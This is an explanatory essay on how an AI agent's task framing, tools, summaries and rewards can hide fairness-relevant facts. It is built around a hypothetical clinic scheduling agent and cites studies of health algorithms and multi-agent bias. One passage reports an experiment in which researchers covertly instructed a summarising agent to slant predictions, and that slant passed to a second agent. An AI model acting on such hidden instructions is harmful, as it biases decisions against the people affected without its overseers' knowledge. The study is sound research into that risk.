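# How task framing, tools and rewards hide fairness-relevant features from AI agents

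## Agents, fairness and hidden features

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal. Most agents today run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more. They act by calling tools. For example, an agent can look up a record, read the result, and then book an appointment or send a message. These agents already screen job applicants, recommend credit decisions and triage patients, as Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench*, a test of whether such agents discriminate.

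An agent doing this kind of work can treat people unfairly even though nobody wants it to. This can happen because the training text contains prejudice, or because the task, the tools or the score leave out something that fairness depends on.

An omission can occur in an agent's task framing, tool interface or reward. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2024 workshop paper by La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, formally describes an agent as having a set of available actions, a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state of the world, and a reward function that assigns a number to every move from one state to the next. With a language model, people write much of this in prose and code. The task framing is how they describe the job, including the goal, the options, the people who count and the agent's role. The tool interface consists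 of the fields, summaries and actions through which the agent reads and changes the world. The reward is the score that the agent's training or instructions push it to raise. A side effect is a consequence of pursuing the goal that is outside the goal itself, as when a delivery route chosen for speed sends lorries past a school.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. A fairness-relevant feature is any fact about people or their situation that bears on whether a decision treats them fairly. Such features can include ordinary facts, such as a bus timetable, as well as protected attributes.

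### The clinic's scheduling agent

Suppose a clinic has an agent book its appointments and scores it on how many are kept. The clinic has 50 early slots and 50 late ones, and 200 patients have asked for one. 150 of them drive and 50 take the bus. Drivers attend 90% of their appointments at any hour. Bus riders attend 90% of late appointments but only 50% of early ones, because the first bus comes too late. The agent's lookup tool returns only a patient's past attendance rate, which is 0.9 for drivers and 0.7 for riders. The riders' rate averages their early and late appointments, so it doesn't show that their attendance depends on the hour.

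On these figures, a slot yields an average of 0.9 kept appointments if it goes to a driver and 0.7 if it goes to a rider, and there are more drivers than slots. The agent therefore gives all 100 slots to drivers, who keep 90 of them. Fifty drivers and all the riders get no slot.

Nobody aimed at that. The manager wanted a full clinic, whoever built the tool wanted a short record, and the exclusion of the riders is a side effect of both. (Whether the agent was also reckless, in the sense of consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk, is a further question.)

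The numbers are invented, but the set-up is plausible. *Transportation barriers to care among frequent health care users* (Cochran, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 323 patients in North Carolina who had public insurance and frequent appointments. Ten of the 18 respondents without a household vehicle (56%) had missed care in the past year because of transport, compared with 49 of the 305 with one (16%). The size of the gap is uncertain because so few respondents lacked a vehicle and under 3% of those invited answered, but respondents without a vehicle were still more likely to have missed care after the researchers adjusted for age, disability, race and the number of clinics nearby. Interviewees in *Overcoming Transportation Barriers for Low-Income Individuals with Chronic Conditions* described similar problems, including infrequent buses and missed appointments. One said the wait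 for the next bus was about three hours.

Scheduling software with this structure also exists. Many clinics overbook because they expect some patients to stay away. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes software that does this with two components. One predicts each patient's probability of showing up. The other arranges the day to minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime. The resulting schedule puts the patients least likely to attend into a double-booked slot or the slot straight after one. If both patients in a double-booked half-hour turn up, one of them waits 30 minutes, and the next patient may wait too. In the American data, Black patients had lower predicted attendance, for reasons that Shanklin and colleagues trace largely to low income, so the long waits fell mostly on them.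 Black patients' waits can be 30% longer than those of others, according to *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, which published the original scheduling study. These patients still got a slot, whereas the riders in the example get nothing, so the harm in the example is easier to count but cruder than the real one.

### Three ideas of fairness

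What exactly is wrong with the clinic's schedule? The literature on algorithms has several answers, of which three matter most for what follows.

One definition of fairness is that groups should receive a benefit at equal rates. Computer scientists call this statistical or demographic parity and write it as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the decision and A the group. At the clinic, 67% of drivers get a slot and 0% of riders do, an access gap of 67 percentage points. Parity would mean 75 slots for drivers and 25 for riders. Much of its appeal is that anyone with the schedule and a list of who travels how can check it. But a group can be treated badly even when the rates are equal. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take little care to invite the strongest of them.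 The clinic could similarly reach parity by giving riders 25 slots, all of them early.

A second idea is that like cases deserve like treatment, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects with Aristotle's notion of justice as consistency. Dwork and colleagues expressed this mathematically. Their rule uses a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which ranges from 0 if they are alike for the purposes of the task to 1 if they are entirely unlike. The decision procedure M assigns each person a probability of each outcome. The rule D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) requires that the difference D between two people's outcome probabilities be no greater than the distance between them.

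How much two patients' chances may differ then depends on how the clinic measures the distance between them. Suppose it uses recorded attendance, which puts a driver and a rider 0.2 apart. If the agent draws lots among the drivers, whose records are identical, each driver has a two in three chance of a slot and each rider has none. The difference of 0.67 exceeds 0.2, so the schedule breaks the rule even on a measure that favours drivers. If the clinic instead measures distance by medical need, two equally ill patients are at distance 0 and should have the same chance however they travel. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the choice of distance is among the hardest parts of their approach. They want the measure to be public and open to argument, and expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.

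The third idea is that changing only a person's protected attribute should not change the decision. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines this precisely using a causal model, a set of equations stating which facts about a person cause which others. The test uses the person's data to infer background factors that the data do not record. It then sets the protected attribute to another value and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the decision. The decision is fair to that person if the probabilities of the possible decisions do not change.

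The recomputing is easy to overlook. Taking the bus is not a protected attribute, but it can result from one, such as disability. For example, a patient may be unable to drive because her sight is severely impaired. If one edits only the "disability" field in her record, her attendance rate is still 0.7 and she still gets no slot, so the agent appears to have ignored her disability. In the causal version, with good sight she might well have driven, built up an attendance rate of 0.9 and had a two in three chance of a slot. By that standard the decision is unfair to her.

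Tests of language models mostly make the simpler kind of change. Morla and colleagues gave models synthetic profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, in sets of six that differed only in a name suggesting a race and a gender. They note that swapping a name is not the causal counterfactual of Kusner and colleagues. No tools run in their test, so a model can ask for more information but never receives any. This design can detect a model that reacts to names, but it would miss the problem at the clinic, where the agent ignores names and the problem comes from the attendance rate.

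Researchers dispute whether the third idea, counterfactual fairness, is distinct from the first, equal rates. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that any algorithm that passes the counterfactual test also gives equal rates, and that a trivial change makes any equal-rates algorithm pass the test. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, disagreed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He argued that for any algorithm with equal rates, there is a causal story that fits the same data and under which the algorithm is unfair to individuals. That seems a good reason to keep the two ideas separate, since checking for equal rates requires only counting, while the counterfactual test requires an account of why people miss appointments. A schedule that satisfies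 one of the three ideas may violate another.

### Three ways a feature can be hidden

A hidden feature is a fairness-relevant feature that the agent does not observe, is not scored on, or does not recognise as relevant. The resulting schedule may look exactly the same in all three cases, with no riders on the list, but each case needs a different repair, usually by different people.

The first kind of hidden feature is one the agent does not observe. The clinic's agent never learns who takes the bus or when the first one arrives, and it could not work this out from the number 0.7, however capable or well-intentioned it was. It needs more information, either from another field in the tool or from asking the patient. NHS England (2024) described a tool that uses this kind of information. It predicts missed appointments, breaks down the reasons why someone may not attend and offers a convenient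 time, such as an evening or weekend slot for people who find it hard to leave work during the day. NHS England reported that missed appointments fell by almost a third in six months at the pilot trust. This is the health service's own figure for a project it was expanding, and it measures attendance, not fairness. The example still shows that software can take account of the reasons behind a low attendance rate.

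Hiding race or disability from an agent, which people sometimes hope will prevent unfairness, can instead cause it. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour without accounting for race will overcharge that group. If race is included, a simple linear regression can subtract the part of the preference for red that race explains, and what remains tracks aggressive driving. Missing data also makes fairness harder to measure. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that measures of group rates and of counterfactual fairness cannot be applied directly when demographic information is incomplete.

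An agent may also see a feature that has no effect on its score. If the clinic's records had an added column for how each patient travels, the agent could see that all 100 slots had gone to drivers, but its score would still be 90. Somebody has to change the score or limit what the agent may do to raise it, because more data would not help.

The work on overbooking suggests how much the choice of remedy matters. Shanklin and colleagues compare four remedies, using results from earlier experiments by some of the same researchers. Dropping individual predictions removed the racial gap in waiting times but made the schedule 14% worse. Keeping the predictions but removing socio-economic data, such as postcode and employment, left a gap of 10% and made the schedule 4% worse, because a patient's history of missed appointments also correlates with race. The other two remedies left the predictions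 alone and changed the objective. Minimising the waiting time of whichever racial group was expected to wait longer left no significant gap and made the schedule only 1% worse. Minimising the waits of the individual patients likely to wait longest, without using race, left a gap of 8% and made the schedule 4% worse.

These results come from one application, in which the predictions were accurate. Where predictions are poor, Shanklin and colleagues would fix them first. The most successful repair also required knowing each patient's race, so a better score may be of little use until the agent can observe the features the score depends on.

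In the remaining case, which is the hardest to spot from outside, the agent observes the feature but fails to see that it matters. For example, a receptionist might type "comes in on the number 14" into a patient's notes, and the agent might read the line but dismiss it as small talk. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar failure in an organisation that looks for the most talented people by selecting those who studied economics. Talented students in the majority culture go into finance, but those in a minority culture go into science and engineering. The organisation therefore picks the wrong members of the minority, though it may select equal proportions of both groups. It knows what everyone studied but not that the choice of subject indicates talent differently in the two cultures.

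The agent lacks moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Adding another field will not fix this, because the relevant fact is already in the agent's input. Adding a term to the score will not help either, unless somebody has already worked out that bus travel matters and written the term accordingly. The remedy has to either improve the agent's moral sensitivity, through training or instructions that get it to ask who could not use a given slot, or bring in a person who knows the bus routes to review the schedule.

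To find out which case it is dealing with, the clinic could add the bus times to the records and run the agent again. If bus riders now get slots, the agent had lacked the information. If they still get none, the clinic could ask the agent which patients its schedule leaves badly off. If the agent names the riders but still books the drivers, the problem is its score. If it cannot name the riders, it has not recognised what the bus times mean.

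## How a task description leaves people out

Before the clinic's agent books its first patient, the clinic has already made four choices for it. The clinic chose to automate the allocation of slots rather than, for example, arranging lifts for patients. It wanted a full day and gave no weight to how long any particular patient goes without a doctor. It gave the agent 50 early slots and 50 late ones to hand out, so the agent cannot offer a telephone appointment or keep the clinic open later. It measured success by the number of kept appointments. The manager may have made all four choices in one sentence, such as "fill the schedule with patients who will turn up".

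Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for translating a real-world problem into a task that a computer can do, with numerical inputs and outputs. Details that look technical can change who benefits. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda, gives the example of software that selects taxpayers for audit. The software can predict either how many dollars a person has misreported or whether the amount exceeds a threshold, and this choice greatly changes which people it selects.

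Something similar could happen at the clinic if it had 170 slots instead of 100. An agent told to rank patients by past attendance would book all 150 drivers and then 20 of the riders. An agent told to accept only patients with a record of at least 0.75 would book only the drivers and leave 20 slots empty. A manager who had asked for "reliable patients first" might not notice which rule the agent was following.

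### What counts as a good customer

Some formulations are objectionable in themselves. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses American universities that calculate how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university could use $20,000 to pay for one poor student. It could instead offer four discounts of $5,000 to attract four richer students, who pay the rest of their fees themselves and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. If the task is to maximise revenue from the aid budget, better predictions will not help the poor student.

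Most formulations look more innocent. To see how they come about, one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months of 2017 and did more than 50 interviews there. The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells those details to car dealers. The trade calls these people "leads".

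CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads, so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer would be able to finance the person. To predict that, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared, so they turned to credit scores. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without each person's consent, and it had approximate ranges for only about a tenth of its leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score over 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score over 500. But many people were in the 476 to 525 range, and the models did little better than chance at predicting which of them scored over 500. Two months later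 the company halted the project.

Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The credit range stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get a loan, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each step was reasonable, but the final task would have treated borrowers differently from the original one. When the aim was to match people with dealers, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to lend to them. With the cut-off, people with scores below 500 might never reach any dealer, even if dealers had lent to such people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the cut-off was worse. Matching would have reproduced the dealers' existing preferences, including their prejudices, while the cut-off might have introduced dealers to borrowers unlike those they had financed.

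Neither version reflected much of what the borrowers wanted. The dealers were the paying clients, and every definition of quality the staff proposed was based on what a dealer would want. A borrower might have cared more about the interest rate.

This is one project at one company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. The system never went into use, so there was no harm to measure. The fieldwork does explain how such choices escape scrutiny. The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of what they were building. The available data, the cost of buying more and the kind of task the software could handle shaped the project far more than anyone's moral views.

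*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) makes the related argument that problem formulation remains informal and relies on the intuitions of people who may never have lived with the problem. It proposes having the groups most exposed to unfair outcomes help work out what causes what. At the clinic, even one bus rider taking part in the discussion would probably have brought up the time of the first bus.

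### Cost in place of need

A US health programme shows what a badly chosen target can do in deployed software. The programme gives patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to score patients and offer them to those who score highest. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

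Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, together with the software's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. Whenever a White patient just above the threshold was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

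The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, without using race, and its makers took cost as a measure of need. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include poor access to transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, and distrust of the health system. Patients who had trouble getting to a doctor had smaller bills, so their scores made them look healthier than they were.

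Checking the software against its own target, cost, would have revealed almost no racial disparity. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Passi and Barocas describe a related problem with arrest records, which some police software uses as a measure of crime. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, the test data contain the same error as the training data, so testing cannot expose it.

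To compare possible targets, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors that differed only in what they predicted, then looked at the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

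The software's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients of its own and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that swaps patients according to how ill they turned out to be, which isn't known in advance. In the experiments, the best of the new predictors reached 26.7%, nearly twice the share under the cost target but well below the simulated figure.

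### Whose waiting counts

The overbooking software that Shanklin and colleagues discuss had a different fault, which came from adding patients' waits together. Waiting time itself was not a poor stand-in for something else, because patients do care about it.

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2022) is the original study of this software. It used about 40,000 appointments at a large outpatient clinic on the East Coast, according to a news report (Jercich, *Study*). The software minimises a total that is the same whether one patient waits 30 minutes or thirty patients wait one minute each, and whether or not the same people wait every time. The schedule with the lowest total can therefore leave the delays with the patients least likely to attend, which is how Black patients at this clinic came to wait about 30% longer than other patients.

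The remedy that closed the gap changed whose waits the schedule minimised, to those of the racial group expected to wait longest. Samorani and colleagues report that the schedule cost about the same as before. Samorani goes further in the INFORMS press release and claims no loss of efficiency, while Shanklin and colleagues give a loss of 1%. The 30% is better read as the effect of this scheduling method on one clinic's patients than as a fact about doctors' offices in general, which is how the press release presents it. A clinic whose groups attend at similar rates would have a smaller gap or none.

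Samorani and colleagues thought it unfair to give the worst slots to the people most likely to miss them, because the obstacles that keep Black patients away have roots in past discrimination, and the schedule penalises them for it a second time. A simpler objection doesn't depend on history. Only patients who turn up can wait, so the delay falls on those who came despite being judged likely to miss their appointments. They wait because of the absences of other patients with similar records.

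### The framing trap

Samorani and colleagues corrected the objective and Obermeyer and colleagues corrected the target, both of which are changes to the software. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this may not be enough, because fairness belongs to a whole institution, and software is only part of it. The "framing trap" is their term for failing to model the entire system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

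Selbst and colleagues describe three places where a designer might draw the boundary of a system. In the narrowest, the algorithmic frame, the designer takes the data as given and asks only how accurately the model gets from inputs to outputs, so fairness cannot come up. In the data frame, the designer also questions the inputs and labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced cost with illness as the label. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the output.

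Their main example is bail. Many American courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will fail to appear for a hearing, and its makers may guarantee that it scores racial groups alike to within some margin. But a judge reads the score and then decides whom to detain. Suppose the software rates 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups as high risk, and the judge detains all of them, plus 10 of the 70 low-risk defendants in one group. The scores still meet the guarantee, but the court detains 30% of one group and 40% of the other.

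Selbst and colleagues argue this from examples and from earlier findings that judges follow such scores inconsistently. The health programme provides some data on the same question. For patients above the 55th percentile, the score only prompted a doctor to consider enrolling them, so doctors could use their knowledge of patients to correct for what it had missed. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and that choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. They concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, since their test found no statistically significant difference between 19.2% and 18.3% (P = 0.83).

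A person at the end of the process may make an unfair formulation worse, as the imagined judge does, or leave it roughly as it was. If the clinic relies on its receptionist to help the bus riders, it should check whether she does.

### When the moral side drops from view

People may miss these problems partly because of how the task is worded. The clinic might ask "Which bookings will give us the best attendance?" or "Which hundred patients should go without an appointment?" In the example, these are the same decision, because each set of bookings leaves a hundred people out. But someone answering the second question would have to think about those people, while the first looks like arithmetic.

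Tenbrunsel and Messick called this effect ethical fading in a 2004 paper on self-deception in unethical behaviour. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the idea that people can overlook the moral aspects of their own decisions. The way a decision is described can make this more likely. At CarCorp, a person with debts who needed a car to get to work would have been a "lead" above or below 500. It would be natural for staff to stop wondering what happened to a lead below the line. However, Passi and Barocas did not test for ethical fading, and staff who never debated the ethics may have had private doubts.

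The same worry applies to language models, because a task's description is usually the only information they have about it. However, measuring how much the wording matters requires experiments that vary the prompt.

Cheong and colleagues study agents that write software. They map 33 peer-reviewed philosophy papers on AI agents, all published since 2023, and draw out questions for software engineers. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to add a page where patients can request appointments. The agent has to decide how long to keep the requests, whether to log patients' personal details, and whether the page will work with a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud for people who cannot see it. If the instructions don't cover these points, the agent will still settle them, perhaps by using the most common default. Cheong and colleagues give the same three examples and observe that these are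 ethical choices that look like implementation details. The agent then submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change for a developer to review. The developer sees that the code works and approves it, and nobody may have made any of the choices deliberately.

For the patient with severely impaired sight, this could be worse than a low attendance score. If she cannot use the page, she cannot ask for an appointment, so she will not be among the 200 patients the scheduling agent considers. An audit of the schedule would miss her too, because it would compare only people who had managed to apply.

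The evidence here is thin. The examples are the researchers' own illustrations, not observations of coding agents at work. The papers behind the argument about fading and deference are about other systems, such as negotiation chatbots and AI companions, and Cheong and colleagues say that nobody has tested their recommendations with software teams. We therefore don't know how often coding agents choose badly. There is much less doubt that they make these choices at all, since any program that stores data must keep it for some length of time.

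### Which omissions do harm

An obvious objection is that every task description has to leave something out. Selbst and colleagues themselves call abstraction essential to computer science, and Passi and Barocas accept that translating a goal into a task is always imperfect and partial. The clinic's instructions leave out bus timetables, but they also leave out patients' shoe sizes, which nobody would call unfair.

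Omitting a fact is harmful if including it would change how the decision treats somebody, that person has a good claim to the different treatment, and nobody later in the process makes up for the omission. Shoe sizes would give the clinic no reason to change any booking, so it does no harm to leave them out. Omitting bus timetables is harmful unless someone makes up for it later, because the timetables would change some bookings, and the bus riders who would benefit have as good a claim to see a doctor as equally ill drivers.

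The condition about claims is a moral one, and people will disagree over it. For instance, it does not settle which of CarCorp's two formulations was fairer, because borrowers have some claim both to a wide choice of lenders and to not facing the dealers' old prejudices again. Claims can also be outweighed. Asking every patient how they travel takes staff time and intrudes a little on their privacy, so a clinic with plenty of late slots might reasonably not ask. How much harm a default does also depends on where it is used. Keeping appointment requests for ten years matters little if they contain invented test data, but it matters a good deal if they record who asked to see a psychiatrist.

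It is easier to find out whether a fact would change the decision, and the health programme suggests how. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three predictors and measured, for each of three outcomes, how much of the total fell among the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest. The predictors were about equally useful, with the best and worst never more than 4.4 percentage points apart, but the share of Black patients in the top 3% varied by 12.6 points. When two versions of a task perform almost equally well but select different people, one version probably leaves out something that matters, and the choice between them is worth re-examining.

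The test takes fairly little work, but it depends on knowing which group each person belongs to. The hospital had recorded its patients' race, whereas the clinic's attendance records don't identify bus riders. Even if the clinic formulated its task in several ways and compared the resulting schedules, it couldn't tell whether bus riders appeared in them or dropped out.

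## What tools and state descriptions conceal

The clinic's agent receives only a past attendance rate for each patient, because whoever built its lookup tool chose to return nothing else. Engineers routinely make choices like this when building agents. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes them as a mapping, φ. The world is in a state s, made up of many features, but the agent receives φ(s) instead. The mapping can highlight features that matter for learning or leave out ones that would hinder it, and engineers normally fix the mapping before learning begins.

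### Situations that look the same

Suppose two states, s and t, differ in a way that bears on fairness, but the agent receives the same description of both, φ(s) = φ(t). The probabilities in its policy depend only on that description, so π(a | φ(s)) = π(a | φ(t)) for every action a. This holds for every policy, so neither a more capable model nor instructions to be fair would help. Drawing lots would not help either, because the odds would be the same in both states.

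In the example town, bus riders attend 90% of late appointments and 50% of early ones. In a hypothetical second town, the buses are equally unreliable all day and riders attend 70% of appointments at any hour. If the riders' past appointments were split evenly between early and late, the tool returns 0.7 for a rider in either town. The agent will therefore treat both towns alike, although only riders in the first benefit from late slots.

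### A trade-off that comes from the tool

Suppose the manager asks how many fewer appointments would be kept if riders got a proportional share, 25 of the 100 slots. The agent has only the two attendance rates, so it estimates 75 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.7 = 85 kept appointments, compared with 90 when every slot goes to a driver. The fairer allocation therefore seems to result in five fewer kept appointments.

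The estimate is reasonable given what the agent knows. About 85 patients would turn up if the agent spread the riders' slots evenly over the day, and 80 if it happened to put all the riders in early slots.

If the agent can also see the slot times and who takes the bus, it can give the riders 25 late slots, which they attend as reliably as drivers do. The expected total is then 75 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.9 = 90, so fairness doesn't reduce attendance. The total would still be 90 if all 50 riders had late slots.

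A manager who saw only the first estimate might decide that fairness was not worth losing five appointments, and believe that he had weighed it against efficiency. Only the second town actually has that trade-off, and no extra field would remove it there. Before accepting a trade-off that an agent reports, it is worth checking whether the agent could see the options that would avoid it. Even an agent that can see them may not choose them, since its score is 90 either way.

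### Fields, lists, summaries and hand-overs

Information often passes through several steps before it reaches an agent. If one step produces the same output for two different situations, later steps cannot distinguish them without going back to the source.

The clinic could lose information about the bus riders' difficulty at almost any step. Its database may record whether a patient attended but have no field for why a patient missed an appointment. If the database has free-text notes, the clinic may redact them for privacy, and a patient who missed three appointments while in hospital will then look like one who forgot them.

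A ranked list can be worse, because it removes people as well as facts. Suppose the tool returns the 100 patients with the best attendance. All of them are drivers, since 150 drivers rank above the first rider. An agent told to give riders 25 slots would find no riders on the list, and it might not know that the tool had cut the list short.

Summaries lose information in a similar way, whether they are numbers, like the rate of 0.7, or words, like "often misses appointments". "Misses mornings, keeps afternoons" is about as short and would have given the agent the information it needed. Information can also be lost in a hand-over between agents, if one agent learns about the bus from a patient but passes only her name and preferred day to the agent that does the booking.

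Some experimental evidence indicates that what one agent writes in a summary affects another agent's decisions. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict which students would fail a course. One agent summarised patterns in the data and another made the predictions. They covertly instructed the summarising agent, but not the predicting agent, to favour female students in borderline cases. On the records of 395 mathematics students, the difference between the sexes in predicted failure rates moved by 23 percentage points in women's favour with Gemini 3 and by 15 points with Qwen 3.6+. With the other three models, it moved by less than seven points in either direction. When the instruction favoured male students instead, the difference moved by no more than seven points with any model.

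A summary can pass a slant to an agent that nobody told to discriminate, though this depends heavily on the model. Because the researchers planted the slant, the experiment doesn't show how much a summary written in good faith leaves out.

### Bias that no single agent accounts for

A system of agents may be unacceptable even if every agent in it seems acceptable when tested alone. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues tested this on two standard datasets in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025). One task was to predict which of 763 customers of a German bank were a high credit risk. The other was to predict which of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year.

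Eight systems for credit and twelve for income each used three different language models from a pool of ten. The models gave their answers with reasons, read one another's, and revised their own until they agreed, for up to five rounds. In one format they read the others' answers from the start, and in the other each wrote an independent draft first. The researchers then compared the results for men and women on several measures.

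The income task provides the clearest example. Working alone, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had gaps in accuracy between men and women of 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 percentage points. When the three discussed each case, the gap was 13.3 points in one format and 13.6 in the other, larger than any member's gap alone. But a different trio, whose members had gaps of 9.5, 10.8 and 10.9 points alone, had gaps of 9.2 and 7.7 points after discussion.

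Across all the simulations, discussion usually made little difference. In the median comparison, the accuracy gap fell by about 3% on income and 8% on credit. In the worst 1% of comparisons, the gap more than doubled, and Madigan and colleagues report increases of up to tenfold on some measures.

That last figure can mislead because the researchers compared each system with each of its members separately. In one trio, the gap in precision (how often a prediction of high income was correct) was 25.6 points, about eleven times Grok 4's own gap of 2.3. But Claude Sonnet 4, also in the trio, had a gap of 27.7 points on its own. The discussion may simply have brought the group closer to its more biased member.

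A system that is more biased than every one of its members would be better evidence of emergent bias. By the accuracy measure, at least eight of the 12 income systems were not. In the trio that was, the excess is about two points, and six changed predictions in the smaller of the two groups being compared would be enough to produce it. Madigan and colleagues conclude that companies should test a multi-agent system as a whole. The results support that advice because the members' separate scores did not reliably predict the system's score, but they are weaker evidence that discussion itself often creates bias.

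Information lost between agents does not explain these results, because every model received the person's full profile, including sex. The discussion may have changed the models' answers, but so may the request for reasons, which the models working alone were told not to give. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. Loss of information could still cause bias where agents hold different records, as in a clinic with one agent for intake and another for scheduling.

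Wu and colleagues make a related claim, that biases planted in several agents combine to more than their sum. In their most elaborate set-up, with the instruction favouring women, this was true of Gemini 3 on the mathematics data. The shifts from planting the bias in each of three agents separately add up to 19 points, but planting it in all three at once produced a shift of 37. The combined shift was also larger than the sum for GPT-5.4, but smaller for the other three models.

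### Why deleting the sensitive field is not enough

Designers sometimes deliberately remove race, sex or disability from an agent's input so that it cannot discriminate on that basis, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. If two people differ only in their race and the tool omits race, the agent has to treat them alike. The approach relies on this property of mappings, which also caused the problem with the buses.

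However, people of different races seldom differ only in race. Dwork and colleagues warn of "redundant encodings", meaning other data that reveal membership of a protected group. They cite a newspaper report about an advertising network that tracked people's browsing, shopping and location and sorted them into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", was made up of people aged 25 to 44 with children, and had a median household income of just over $50,000. A credit card company used the groups to decide which card to show a visitor. A company with data like these could steer members of a minority towards worse offers without recording anyone's race.

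Correlation alone seems too weak a test of whether a feature is a proxy for race or sex, since almost any fact about a person correlates slightly with both. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) also require that the correlation be close and that the feature causally influence what the model does. The clinic's attendance rate meets both conditions as a proxy for bus use, because it is 0.9 for every driver and 0.7 for every rider, and it determines who gets a slot. If the clinic's records had a column for bus use, deleting it would not change who gets a slot.

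Deleting the proxies too may not solve the problem, because a model with more data has more ways to reconstruct the removed information. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that proxy discrimination will become a more fundamental problem as AI improves and datasets grow. Some proxies also have legitimate uses, such as past attendance in predicting future attendance.

Deleting a protected attribute can even increase a proxy's weight in a model, as with the insurer that set prices by car colour. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose an outcome y = βx + γa, where a is the protected attribute, x is another feature, and a rises by δ on average when x rises by one. A linear model fitted on x alone will give x a weight of β + γδ instead of β.

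For example, imagine another clinic with steps at its entrance. Disability lowers a patient's chance of attending by 20 percentage points, and living in an outer district lowers it by 5. In the outer district 60% of patients are disabled, compared with 10% elsewhere. If the clinic deletes the disability field, its model will lower its prediction for everyone in the outer district by 5 + 20 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 15 points, triple the effect of living there. Ten of those points are due to disability, but the model also applies them to residents who can manage the steps.

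*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) discusses this problem for variables such as postcodes and credit scores. It proposes a method for removing the proxy effect while keeping accuracy that would be lost by banning these variables. In the example, the clinic could fit the model with disability included, then predict as if every patient had the same disability status. The deduction for the address would return to 5 points. But the clinic can only do this if it has recorded who is disabled.

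Dwork and colleagues' paper has "awareness" in its title partly because somebody has to know enough about the groups to judge which people are alike for a given purpose.

### Measuring a gap without knowing the groups

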